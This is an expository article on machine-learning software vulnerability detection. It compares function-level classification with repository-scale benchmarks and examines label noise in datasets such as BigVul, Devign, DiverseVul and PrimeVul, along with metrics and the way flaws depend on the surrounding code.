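# Function-level vulnerability classification and repository-scale vulnerability detection

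## Judging one function and searching a whole codebase

Vulnerability detection means finding flaws in a program that an attacker could use to crash it, read its data or take it over. Researchers have set machine-learning systems two different tasks of this kind. In function-level classification, a model labels a single function, taken out of its program, as vulnerable or not vulnerable. In repository-scale detection, a system must find the flaws in a complete codebase, with no hint about which code to look at. High scores on single functions have not reliably predicted success on whole codebases, and researchers disagree about why.

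A function is a block of code that other code can run by name. The code that runs it is its caller, and any function it runs is a callee. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in the language C. The function, `parse_record`, reads a length from incoming data and then copies that many bytes into a buffer with room for 64. The vulnerability is that an attacker can put a large number in the length field and make the program write past the end of the buffer. The fix is one added line that rejects any length greater than the buffer's size.

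CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities in particular products, each with its own number. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a public catalogue of types of weakness, and the flaw in `parse_record` would fall under CWE-787, the out-of-bounds write. Developers store a project's history as a series of commits, each a change to the code. The commit that repaired a known vulnerability is called its fixing commit.

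### Input, output and success

*Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) formally defined the function-level task. The model takes the source code of one function and outputs 1 if it is vulnerable or 0 if it is not. It succeeds when its output matches the label in the dataset. It does not have to identify the faulty line, the type of weakness or how an attacker would reach it. The task looks crude now, but it was more fine-grained than that of most earlier systems, which predicted only whether a whole source file or application was likely to contain a flaw.

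Repository-scale detection has no standard form. The purest version is in *CWE-bench* (2026), where an agent (a language model that works in steps with tools such as file search) receives a repository and an instruction that describes the system and the threats it faces. The agent is not told what weakness to look for, where it is or how many vulnerable places there are.

Other benchmarks give the agent some information about the vulnerability. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) provides a repository and the general CWE description of one weakness. The agent searches the repository with read-only commands and returns a list of files, which is compared with the files that the real fix changed. A second run, on the repaired repository, tests whether the agent reports nothing. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more information, the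 title and description of the published security advisory, but requires a more detailed answer. The agent must name the place where outside input enters, the operation where the harm occurs, and the path through the code between them. An answer counts only if both end points lie within five lines of the reference.

A paper that uses "project-level" in its title or abstract therefore may not have tested searching a whole project. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) points out that several earlier evaluations described this way used only functions near code that developers had changed to fix a known CVE. These tests give the model more code than a single-function test does, but the model doesn't have to find the relevant part of the codebase.

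Success is also harder to score when searching a whole codebase. Every item in a function dataset has a label, but nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large codebase. Benchmark builders therefore score agents against the flaws they know about, and *SWE-Test* (2026) notes that an agent gets no credit for finding a different but real one.

A human security reviewer chooses which code to read, judges it, and then confirms any suspected flaw, for instance by building an input that triggers it. Function-level classification covers only the judging. It leaves out the choosing, which is a large job. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, list 91,392 functions for the Linux kernel and 153,057 for the browser Chromium. Repository-scale detection covers choosing and judging, and whether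 it also covers confirming depends on the benchmark. The agents of Priyanshu and colleagues cannot run any code, while *SWE-Test* treats building inputs, running them and learning from the result as part of discovery itself.

Confirming a flaw changes what can be claimed about it. Nong and colleagues explain that, in the `parse_record` example, a "vulnerable" label shows only that someone asserted a flaw. The fix shows that a developer with the right to change the code thought it worth repairing. If an input with a length of 65,535 makes the program misbehave, the flaw is reachable, at least in the environment where someone ran the program.

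### From fixing commits to labelled functions

A classifier needs thousands of labelled functions to learn from, and fixing commits supply them. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DIVERSEVUL*, describe the usual recipe, which goes roughly like this:

1. Find fixing commits. Chen and colleagues crawled two websites that track security issues and followed the links to the code changes.
2. Take every function that the commit changed, along with the functions in the same files that it left alone.
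3. Label the old version of each changed function vulnerable.
4. Label the new version safe, and the untouched functions too.
5. Remove exact duplicates.

For `parse_record`, the version without the length check enters the dataset as vulnerable and the version with the check enters as safe. If the same commit also changed one of its callers, perhaps just to handle the new error, the caller's old version enters as vulnerable too, even if nothing was wrong with it. This is one source of label noise.

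Dataset builders differ most in how they find the commits. Fan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, built BigVul from the CVE catalogue. They took the entries from 2002 to 2019 that linked to a public code repository and traced them to 4,432 commits in 348 projects.

To build the Devign dataset, Zhou and colleagues instead selected commits whose messages contained security-related keywords such as "DoS" or "injection". Four security researchers then spent about 600 hours sorting these into commits that fixed a vulnerability and commits that did not. The old versions of functions changed in the fixes became the vulnerable examples, and the old versions of functions changed in the other commits became the safe ones. The researchers checked commits rather than individual functions, so each function took its label from the commit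 it came from.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PrimeVul, a dataset meant to have more accurate labels. It merges BigVul, DiverseVul and two similar collections, and keeps a function's "vulnerable" label only if the commit changed no other function or the official CVE description pointed to that function. PrimeVul also contains 5,480 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, for testing whether a detector can tell the two apart.

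| Dataset | Year | Functions | Share labelled vulnerable | Source of the commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign, as collected | 2019 | 58,965 | 47% | Keywords in commit messages, then human review |
| Devign, as released | 2019 | 26,037 | 46% | The same, for two of the four projects |
| BigVul | 2020 | 264,919 | 4.5% | CVE entries |
| DiverseVul | 2023 | 349,437 | 5.4% | Security issue websites |
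| PrimeVul | 2024 | 235,768 | 3.0% | Earlier datasets, with stricter labelling |

### Precision, recall and F1

The share of vulnerable functions differs by a factor of more than ten across these datasets, which affects how to read a score. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable, and a detector might flag 60, 40 of which are vulnerable.

Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 40 / 60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of flaws caught: 40 / 50, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

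F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 0.73. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything in a test set like this one or by flagging only the function it rates most likely to be vulnerable.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is much less informative when flaws are rare. A detector that never raises an alarm would be 95% accurate on this test set. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) makes the same point about BigVul, where calling every function safe gives an accuracy of 95.5%. Such a detector has an F1 of zero because it catches no flaws.

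A detector's F1 depends on the proportion of vulnerable functions in the test data. Zhou and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.73 for their 2019 model on their combined data, where nearly half the functions were vulnerable. When they resampled the test data so that only 10% were vulnerable, a share they considered closer to industrial practice, F1 fell to 0.27. There were far more safe functions for each vulnerable one, so the model had more chances to raise a false alarm.

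The formula also works for a list of files. Suppose a fix changed three files and an agent names two, one of them correctly. Its precision is 0.50, its recall 0.33 and its file-level F1 0.40. Priyanshu and colleagues score each repository this way and average the results.

### How the single function became the standard question

Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published between 2020 and 2024 at leading software engineering and security conferences and in the main journals. Of these, 88% defined the problem at the function level. That share rose every year, from 57% in 2021 to 95% in 2024, even as language models were making longer inputs possible. Only 10 of the 81 papers worked with files, programs, commits or repositories.

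Dataset use was just as concentrated. BigVul and Devign each appeared in 36 papers, and ReVeal, a dataset drawn from Chromium and the Linux distribution Debian, appeared in 22. Fifty-three papers used at least one of the three. The survey describes the work that set the standard, but not everything that people were trying, because it leaves out workshops, preprints and industrial work.

The effort of labelling explains a good part of this. An expert needs time to decide whether a function is flawed, and Ding and colleagues cite a hand-labelled dataset, SVEN, with only 1,606 functions. Researchers could avoid this work by taking labels from commits that fix vulnerabilities. Nong and colleagues say this turned a problem of expert judgement into one of data engineering, because a developer had already decided that something needed repair and a script could collect the result. Stronger evidence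 still takes far more work to gather. Nong and colleagues mention one benchmark whose builders processed roughly 2,500 sources and 448 CVEs and ended up with 23 cases that had a working exploit.

Single functions also suited the models of the time. The language models that Chen and colleagues compared in 2023 had between 60 million and 220 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and could process only a short stretch of code. Even some single functions were too big. Zhou and colleagues converted each function into a graph and, to save computation, dropped those with more than 500 nodes, about 15% of the total. A parser can also process a single function without the surrounding project being compiled, and compiling old versions of hundreds of projects would be very tedious.

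Finally, the format produced a single score, so anyone could compare a new model with earlier ones on the same functions, labels and yes-or-no question. Risse and colleagues found that F1 was the dominant measure, and that researchers treated the technique with the fewest classification errors as the best at detecting vulnerabilities. It is easy to miss that this assumes that sorting a dataset correctly amounts to finding vulnerabilities.

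### A score of 0.96

Judged by F1 score, function-level vulnerability detection looked close to solved. *Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (2022) reports an F1 of 0.96 on BigVul for a combination of DeepDFA, a model that follows how values move through a function, and UniXcoder, a language model trained on code. Precision was 0.98 and recall 0.95, which, taken at face value, means that the detector catches nineteen out of twenty flaws and that only about one in fifty of its alarms is false.

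*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020), the paper that introduced ReVeal, tested four published techniques on its new real-world data and found that performance dropped by about 73% on average. After retraining on the new data, the drop was still 54%. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues tested four earlier detectors on entire codebases. Two of them had F1 scores between 0.90 and 0.93 on their original datasets. Across the four, F1 fell by as much as 91 percentage points and precision by as much as 95, so in the worst case no more than one alarm in twenty was right. Some of the "false" alarms may have been flaws that nobody had reported yet, which is why Chakraborty and colleagues call functions with no reported flaw "uncertain" rather than safe. Unreported flaws probably don't account for such a large drop, though.

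Newer systems do not close the gap either, at least on these benchmarks. In September 2026 Priyanshu and colleagues reported results for 27 models. The best, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, reached a file-level F1 of 0.229, and in 38.4% of the tasks no model named a single correct file. In August 2026 the best agent tested by Ji and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash running in the agent software OpenHands, found 7 of the 31 hardest advisories (22.58%), even though it was given the advisory's description.

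Neither figure is directly comparable with the 0.96. The unit is different, Priyanshu and colleagues allowed only 15 terminal commands per repository, and the agents that Ji and colleagues ran on the hard cases did not use the strongest models available. The 2024 results are harder to attribute to such differences, because the same four detectors were tested on both single functions and whole codebases. Either their high scores on single functions measured something other than the ability to recognise a flaw, or they had that ability but something about whole codebases prevented them from using it successfully.

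## The view that many functions are mislabelled

One explanation for the gap is that many of the labels are wrong. The usual method labels a function vulnerable if a fixing commit changed it. If a large share of those functions never contained a flaw, a detector can score well by reproducing the labelling errors.

Risse and colleagues checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul and judged that only 39 were the source of a vulnerability. If the same share holds across the dataset and the functions labelled safe really are safe, a detector that flagged every vulnerable function and no others would have a precision of 1.00 against BigVul's labels but a recall of only 0.39, giving an F1 of 0.56. The combination of DeepDFA and UniXcoder had an F1 of 0.96. Its recall of 0.95 means that it flagged about 95 of every 100 functions labelled vulnerable, and at least 56 of those 95 would have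 been mislabelled. If the audit is right, a detector could score 0.96 only by also picking up on whatever the mislabelled functions have in common.

### Where the wrong labels come from

Risse and colleagues also recorded why each wrong label was wrong.

| Cause of the wrong label | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commit fixed no vulnerability | 13 (21%) | 27 (54%) | 1 (3%) |
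| The function changed only to fit the fix | 29 (48%) | 19 (38%) | 23 (66%) |
| The edit had nothing to do with the fix | 19 (31%) | 4 (8%) | 11 (31%) |
| Wrong labels per 100 functions | 61 | 50 | 35 |

Commits that fix no vulnerability were the main problem in Devign, which relied on a keyword search. Ding and colleagues found Devign commits about "instrument memory management" and leak-checking code that had no bearing on security, although human reviewers had approved them. In *CleanVul*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that their own search of GitHub matched a commit to a computer game because its message mentioned an attack on peaceful towns. DiverseVul has almost no errors of this kind, probably because its commits come from security issue trackers. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026) audited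 labels on whole commits and found a similar pattern, with errors concentrated in commits that had no CVE.

A function that changes only to fit the fix is often a caller of the faulty one, as in the `parse_record` example. A single fix can affect many callers. If a developer adds a parameter for a buffer's size, for example, every caller has to pass it.

Developers also make unrelated edits in the same commit as a security fix. Li and colleagues describe a commit that blocks cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in a web page, but also corrects a licence notice, adds a test and removes unused imports. Chen and colleagues found that 4% of the DiverseVul labels they checked were wrong because the commit had changed only spaces in the function.

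The exact share of wrong labels due to each cause is uncertain. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, attributed 47% of BigVul's wrong labels to misidentified commits, more than twice the share that Risse and colleagues found. Most of these labels came from Chromium, which supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions. BigVul often linked Chromium's vulnerability reports to the wrong code change. But Croft and colleagues classified only 32 wrong BigVul labels, so classifying a few of them differently would change the percentages noticeably.

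### One commit, four labels

A single fix can produce several wrong labels. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, traced four of BigVul's vulnerable functions to the commit that fixed CVE-2019-11922 in the compression library zstd. According to the CVE entry, an attacker could write past the end of the output buffer if a program supplied one that was too small. The commit changed four functions in the compressor, so BigVul labels all four vulnerable. Three of the changes only add calls that print debugging messages.

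The fourth function, `ZSTD_buildCTable`, stored a byte in the output buffer without first checking that there was room. To confirm this, Zhang and Chen had an AI agent rebuild the library as it stood just before the fix, using AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports invalid memory accesses. The agent's first attempt was useless because its own test code made the bad write and the library never ran. After trying many buffer sizes and input shapes, it built a 40-record input that filled the buffer just before the function stored its byte. Given this input, the old version wrote one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, while the fixed version returned an error.

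The tests also ran the other three functions, including the lines that the commit had changed, and these caused no fault. One of them, `ZSTD_compressSequences_internal`, calls `ZSTD_buildCTable` and so appeared in the chain of calls that led to the bad write. Zhang and Chen do not consider a function vulnerable for that reason alone, and they changed all three labels. The CVE entry also wrongly classes the flaw as a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations, when the cause was a missing size check.

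### Why the audits disagree

Four groups of researchers have checked samples of the labels by hand, and their estimates of how many "vulnerable" labels are right differ widely.

| Audit | Functions checked | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul | Does a caller of the faulty function count? | Does a function holding only part of a flaw count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues, 2023 | 70 per dataset | 54% | 80% | – | Yes | Yes |
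| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | 50 from DiverseVul, 50 from three older datasets | 25% | – | 60% | No | No |
| Ding and colleagues, 2024 | 50 per dataset | – | 24% | – | No | No |
| Risse and colleagues, 2024 | 100 per dataset | 39% | 47% | 65% | No | Only if it is the source |

Part of the disagreement is about what a vulnerable function is. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed code was relevant to the reported vulnerability, and accepted the label in doubtful cases such as callers. Chen and colleagues accepted a label only if the flaw existed within that one function, as did Ding and colleagues. Ding and colleagues describe a denial-of-service flaw in which an attacker makes a program call a receiving function repeatedly. The commit that fixed it also changed a function that only shifts some values. They classed that function as not vulnerable because it cannot cause the problem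 alone.

For BigVul, these definitions account for most of the difference. Chen and colleagues judged 25% of its labels correct, but another 16% were on functions involved in flaws spread over several functions, and 9% were on functions changed to stay consistent with the fix. The three total 50%, close to the 54% that Croft and colleagues found. The 25% is a rough figure, since the published percentages imply that 8 of 32 functions were judged correctly labelled.

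The estimates for Devign are harder to reconcile. Ding and colleagues attribute 18% of its labels to flaws spread over several functions. Counting those labels as correct would raise their estimate of correct labels only from 24% to 42%, still far below the 80% that Croft and colleagues found. Most of the remaining disagreement is over whether the commits fixed a vulnerability at all. About 5 of the 70 functions that Croft and colleagues checked came from commits that didn't, compared with 27 of 100 for Risse and colleagues. Ding and colleagues judged 58% of their sample irrelevant to security, mostly because the commit itself was irrelevant. Chance differences in sampling can't produce a range that wide, so the reviewers must have judged similar commits differently. Croft and colleagues checked only functions labelled vulnerable, which contradicts Risse and colleagues' suggestion that the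 80% is higher partly because it includes functions labelled safe.

Even reviewers who share a definition often disagree. The two researchers who labelled functions for Risse and colleagues agreed 82% of the time before they discussed their differences. Some patches may have no clear answer. *Mono* (2025) calls a patch "undecidable" when the developer may have fixed a serious vulnerability or may just have added a precaution because they weren't sure what another function would do.

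### Stricter rules for assigning labels

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to avoid such errors. They left out Devign because so many of its commits were unrelated to security, and labelled a function vulnerable only if it met at least one of two rules:

- OneFunc labels a function vulnerable if it is the only function that a security-related commit changed.
- NVDCheck uses the descriptions in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where analysts add detail to CVE entries. It labels a function vulnerable if the description names it. If the description names the file instead, the function qualifies only if the commit changed no other function in that file.

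Ding and colleagues judged 86% of the OneFunc labels and 92% of the NVDCheck labels correct, in samples of 50 functions each. Both rates are close to the 94% they measured for SVEN, the small dataset that experts labelled by hand.

The rules improve accuracy by discarding data. OneFunc rejects the zstd commit because it changed four functions, so the one vulnerable function is discarded along with the three mislabelled ones unless the NVD description identifies it. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) object to this loss in *Beyond the Diff*. Their dataset, VulSpot, applies similar tests but attaches a confidence level to each label. A function is rated "high" if the commit changed nothing else or the CVE description names it, "medium" if it was the only changed function in its file, and "low" if its file had several changed functions and the commit message names it. In the C and C++ part of VulSpot,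 81% of vulnerable functions are rated "high". Ouchebara and Dupont had not yet checked by hand how accurate each level is.

Datasets that mark the faulty lines within a function usually mark the lines that the fix deleted or modified, but in 32.6% of VulSpot's vulnerable C and C++ functions, the fix only added code. The fix for `parse_record` also only added code, so the old version has no deleted line to mark. In such cases, VulSpot marks an existing statement that shares a variable with the added code, such as the copy operation that a new length check protects. This gives a location to 99.3% of the functions that would otherwise have none, but the location is not always reliable. For about 28% of them, the best available link to the added code is just a shared name.

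Li and colleagues instead used a language model, combined with fixed rules, to filter out harmless changes. This raised the share of correct labels in their data from 28.7% to 90.6%, and the method works for commits with no NVD entry. They classified 136 of the harmless changes by hand and found that 41% were edits to tests and 38% were ordinary bug fixes.

### Checking labels by running the code

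Zhang and Chen applied the process they used on zstd to all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. The agent, Claude Opus 5.0 running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, took about 20 minutes per function, and the work cost around $60,000.

For each function, the agent rebuilt the program as it stood before the fix and compared the dataset's copy of the function with the original, because the copy can be incomplete. One BigVul entry contains only 23 lines of a 129-line function and omits the faulty code, so the extract runs without any problem. The agent then used the fix to work out what might have gone wrong and attacked the function, adjusting the input after each failure. If an attack worked, it ran the same input on the fixed version. When it couldn't build the whole program, it compiled the function with the types, checks and callees it needed and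 ran it in a test harness.

A failed attack does not prove that a function is safe, because the agent may not have found the right input. Zhang and Chen therefore set seven conditions for changing a label to "not vulnerable". The agent had to keep complete logs, show that the function ran, save an input aimed at the suspected flaw, use a tool able to detect that flaw, record how widely it searched, test the complete function, and show that the disputed lines ran. It also needed a reason in the source code for rejecting the label, such as an existing check that handled the dangerous input. If any of this was missing, the function stayed undecided.

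| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerable | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% |
| Label changed to not vulnerable | 43.4% | 1.5% | 10.6% |
| Attacked but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% |
| No usable test | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Functions audited | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 |

The agent confirmed 56% of DiverseVul's labels, rejected only about a tenth and left a third undecided, so the true share of correct labels could be much higher than 56%. BigVul has a more serious problem, because the agent rejected more of its labels than it confirmed.

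Two of the paper's authors reviewed 581 of the decisions without seeing the agent's conclusions. They supported 90% to 92% of the confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 93% to 99% of the changed labels. They had helped write the criteria, so the comparison with outside audits is a useful second check. On BigVul, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of 92 functions (77%) and with Croft and colleagues on 43 of 63 (68%). The two teams agreed with each other on 77% of the 70 functions that both checked.

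The agent "confirmed" a function if a test exposed a real defect in it, even if the defect was not the one in the CVE entry, the fix did not remove it, or an attacker could not reach it in the finished program. This explains most of the disagreement with Risse and colleagues on BigVul. In 17 of the 21 disputed cases, the agent confirmed a function that they had judged secure. They attributed seven of the reported flaws to a different function and thought that the other ten commits were not security fixes. The agent may have found real bugs in some of these functions, but their original labels would then be correct only by chance.

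### How corrected labels change the scores

Zhang and Chen scored five detectors against the original labels, then rescored the same trained models against the corrected labels. They also retrained each detector on corrected data. The table gives F1 scores on BigVul. For the last two columns, the test set excludes the functions Zhang and Chen had relabelled.

| Detector | Original labels | Same model, corrected labels | Retrained, corrected labels | Same model, changed functions left out | Retrained, changed functions left out |
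|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| LineVul | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| DeepDFA | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ReVeal | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Devign | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The F1 score of CodeT5, a language model trained on code, falls from 0.88 to 0.61 when the same model is scored against corrected labels. Its recall stays at 0.83, but its precision drops from 0.94 to 0.48 because functions that had counted as hits become false alarms. The steady recall suggests that CodeT5 had been flagging mislabelled functions at about the same rate as those with a confirmed flaw.

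Croft and colleagues saw something similar in 2023 with LineVul, a detector built on the language model CodeBERT. They tested it only on functions labelled vulnerable, so under the original labels every alarm counted as correct. After they corrected the labels by hand, precision fell by 29% on Devign, where 20% of the sampled labels were wrong, and by 50% on BigVul, where 46% were wrong. On both datasets precision fell by more than the share of wrong labels, whereas it would have fallen by less if LineVul had recognised the mislabelled functions as harmless.

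Retraining recovers some of the loss for four of the five detectors on BigVul. But when the test excludes the functions with changed labels, every retrained detector except DeepDFA does worse than the original. The benefit on BigVul therefore seems to come mostly from learning not to flag the mislabelled functions, rather than getting better at finding real flaws. On DiverseVul, retraining helps four of the five detectors on both versions of the test.

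These comparisons are rough. The corrected test sets also leave out undecided functions and duplicates, so the mix of functions changes along with the labels. For three of the detectors on BigVul, Zhang and Chen also reset the score above which the model flags a function. They trained each model only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

### What wrong labels can explain

Wrong labels can explain why a score near 0.9 on BigVul is weak evidence that a detector can find vulnerabilities. They can also explain some false alarms on real codebases, since a detector trained on harmless functions marked vulnerable will learn to flag similar code. But CodeT5 still scores 0.82 on BigVul when the mislabelled functions are removed from the test, so bad labels are not the only reason for its high score.

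PrimeVul is a bigger problem for this view. Its labels held up in both the manual audit and the execution tests, yet the best of the five models that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned on it in 2024 reached an F1 of only 0.21. With 92% of the vulnerable labels correct, and on the same assumptions as before, a perfect detector would score about 0.96. Unreported flaws among the functions labelled safe would lower that score, because the detector would flag them and lose precision. Croft and colleagues cite an earlier dataset of theirs with at least twice as many unreported flaws as known ones. If PrimeVul had exactly twice as many, a perfect detector's F1 would be about 0.47, still more than double the best model's. It would fall to 0.21 only if there were roughly seven unreported flaws for each known one.

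Training on other clean data doesn't close the gap either. Li and colleagues trained CodeBERT on their filtered dataset and tested it on equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul. It classified 58% of them correctly, and guessing would get 50%. Zhang and Chen merged their three corrected datasets and trained the same five detectors on the result. The best detector, CodeT5, still missed 60% of the vulnerable functions, and more than half of its alarms were false.

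## The view that a function alone cannot settle the answer

Risse and colleagues argue that a function's text almost never contains enough information to determine whether the function is vulnerable. The same function can be vulnerable in one program and harmless in another, depending on the code around it, so they consider the function-level question ill-posed even when every label is correct. They call a flaw context-dependent if nobody can establish it from the function's text alone.

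### A division by zero in TensorFlow

The main example is `ResizeOutputTensors`, a function in the machine-learning library TensorFlow that prepares to split an array into equal parts. It receives the number of parts as an argument, `num_splits`, and checks that the array divides evenly by testing whether `input_size % num_splits == 0`. The `%` operator gives the remainder of a division, so if `num_splits` is zero, the check itself divides by zero and the program crashes.

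Whether this is a vulnerability depends on the callers. If all of them reject zero before calling the function, the crash cannot happen. The function's text doesn't show whether they do, but NIST's official record of the flaw, *CVE-2021-29599 Detail* (2021), states that an attacker can craft a model that makes `num_splits` zero.

DiverseVul therefore correctly labels the function vulnerable. But another program could contain the same function and have callers that always reject zero, and there the correct label would be "not vulnerable". A classifier given only the function must return the same label for both programs. The true label v(f, c) depends on the function f and its context c, while the classifier computes h(f). If v(f, c₁) = 1 and v(f, c₂) = 0, no h is correct in both contexts, however much data it was trained on.

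The `parse_record` example has the same gap. The function gets the length by calling `read_len`, which might never return more than 64. The example includes a comment that an attacker controls the length, but real functions seldom have one.

### All 151 flaws needed more context

To measure how common this is, Risse and colleagues went back to their label audit, which had confirmed 151 of 300 functions from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul as the real source of a vulnerability. The same two reviewers examined each of the 151 and concluded that no one could detect any of the flaws from the function alone.

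The two reviewers agreed on 82% of functions when deciding whether the label was right, and on 98% when deciding whether the flaw depended on context. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.64 for the labels and 0.96 for context dependence.

The kappa of 0.96 is probably weak evidence of how well the reviewers could tell a context-dependent flaw from a self-contained one. Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so an observed agreement of 0.98 and a kappa of 0.96 imply a chance agreement of about 0.5. That happens when the answers split about evenly between two categories, but the 151 functions all ended up in one. The calculation therefore probably covered all 300 functions, about half of which the reviewers had already set aside as secure.

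They also drew 30 functions labelled secure from each dataset and tried to think of a reasonable context in which each would cause a vulnerability. They succeeded for 82 of the 90. One of these was `HTTP_Clone`, from the web cache Varnish, which copies fields from one record to another. The researchers wrote a short program that passes it a null pointer (an address that points to nothing), and the function crashes when it tries to read from that address.

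Risse and colleagues sorted the 151 real flaws by the kind of information that the function's text lacked.

| Missing information | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an external function does | 19 | 20 | 34 | 73 (48%) |
| What values the arguments can take | 16 | 22 | 26 | 64 (42%) |
| Global variables and macros | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 (6%) |
| How a data type is declared | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 (2%) |
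| The environment the program runs in | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 (1%) |

One BigVul function, from a wireless driver, copies a block of data supplied by another function into a buffer. Nobody can tell whether the block could be too long without reading that other function. In the image library JasPer, a macro set elsewhere determines whether a buffer has a fixed size or one that fits the data. A flaw can also depend on the environment, for example by appearing only if a certain file exists on the user's machine.

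Only the 64 flaws that depend on arguments directly involve calling context. For a larger number, the missing code is in functions that the flawed function calls, so a detector given only the callers as context would still lack the code it needed in many cases.

### Latent and manifest bugs

Developers of static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, have dealt with this problem for years. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a C function, `deref(x)`, that writes the number 10 to the address `x`. The function crashes if `x` is null, but most programmers would consider it harmless because callers are implicitly required to pass a non-null `x` (a precondition). A tool that reported every such function would overwhelm its users with false alarms.

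Le and colleagues therefore divide bugs into two kinds. A latent bug occurs only if the caller creates certain conditions, such as passing a null pointer. A manifest bug can occur whatever the caller does. *Outcome Logic* (2023) formally defines an error as manifest if it is reachable from every possible starting state. The error in `deref` is reachable only from states in which `x` is null, so it is latent.

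Their tool, Pulse-X, analyses one function at a time and records the conditions under which the function fails. It generally doesn't report a latent bug until it finds a caller that meets those conditions. If a function `foo` always calls `deref` with a null pointer, Pulse-X reports a manifest bug in `foo`. The documentation for Infer's *Pulse*, Meta's related tool, describes the same rule. According to Le and colleagues, developers at Meta fixed more than 80% of the null-pointer bugs reported under a slightly relaxed version of the rule.

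A tool can analyze a function by itself and still avoid the problem that Risse and colleagues describe if it outputs a condition ("this fails if `num_splits` is zero") instead of a label. When the tool reaches the callers, it checks whether the condition can hold.

A manifest bug can still be impossible to see in the function's text alone. Pulse-X reported that `ssl_excert_prepend`, a function in the encryption library OpenSSL, could crash because it requests memory through `app_malloc` and never checks whether the request succeeded. An OpenSSL maintainer replied that the report was a false alarm because `app_malloc` stops the program if it can't get memory. But OpenSSL had two functions with that name, and the one in its test code returned a null pointer instead, so the maintainer accepted the report.

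No caller could prevent this bug, so it was manifest. But whether it existed depended on which `app_malloc` the program used, and even someone who knew the codebase got that wrong at first. Some of the 73 flaws that depend on external functions may be manifest in the same way.

Pulse-X reports `foo`, the caller that passes the null pointer, whereas Risse and colleagues counted only the callee as vulnerable when a fix could have gone into either function. Their choice probably made dependence on arguments more common in their sample. Counting the callers as vulnerable instead would not have made those flaws self-contained, however, because a reader would then need to see the callee.

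### When the repair and the harm are in different functions

The OpenSSL maintainer fixed the bug by changing `app_malloc`, although the crash would have occurred in the code that used its result. In *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024; not the CleanVul team) measured how often the fix and the harmful effect are in different functions. They collected 769 known vulnerabilities from 53 C and C++ products. For each, they identified the patch site, where developers repaired the code, and the trigger site, where the harmful effect first occurs.

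The tool VulTrigger follows the variables involved in a vulnerability's fix through the program to a statement where an error could occur, such as an array access. It found a correct trigger site for about 70% of the vulnerabilities, so at least two researchers also checked each case by hand.

The patch site and trigger site were in different functions for 24.3% of the vulnerabilities. In most of these (18.1% of the total), the repaired function called the one where the harm occurred, directly or through other functions. In the rest (6.2%), the harm occurred after the repaired function had returned. The path between the two sites passed through 2.8 functions on average, including the functions at both ends.

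In CVE-2015-8662, the function `dwt_decode53` reads an array at position `ndeclevels - 1`, which is outside the array if `ndeclevels` is zero. The fix added a check for zero to `ff_dwt_decode`, which calls `dwt_decode53`. The usual labelling method would mark `ff_dwt_decode` as vulnerable, even though it mainly chooses which decoding function to call. A model that saw only `ff_dwt_decode` would not see the faulty array access.

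The 24.3% figure understates how many flaws depend on context. In the TensorFlow example, the developers made the fix in the function that crashes, but the flaw depends on what the callers pass in.

Li and colleagues also tested five function-level detectors: VulBERTa, LineVul, Devign, ReVeal and VulCNN. They trained each one on the ReVeal dataset and set it to catch about 80% of the vulnerable functions overall. The average F1 for identifying the function that needed repair was 0.60 when both sites were in one function and 0.54 when they were in different functions. Li and colleagues concluded that flaws spread over several functions are harder to detect.

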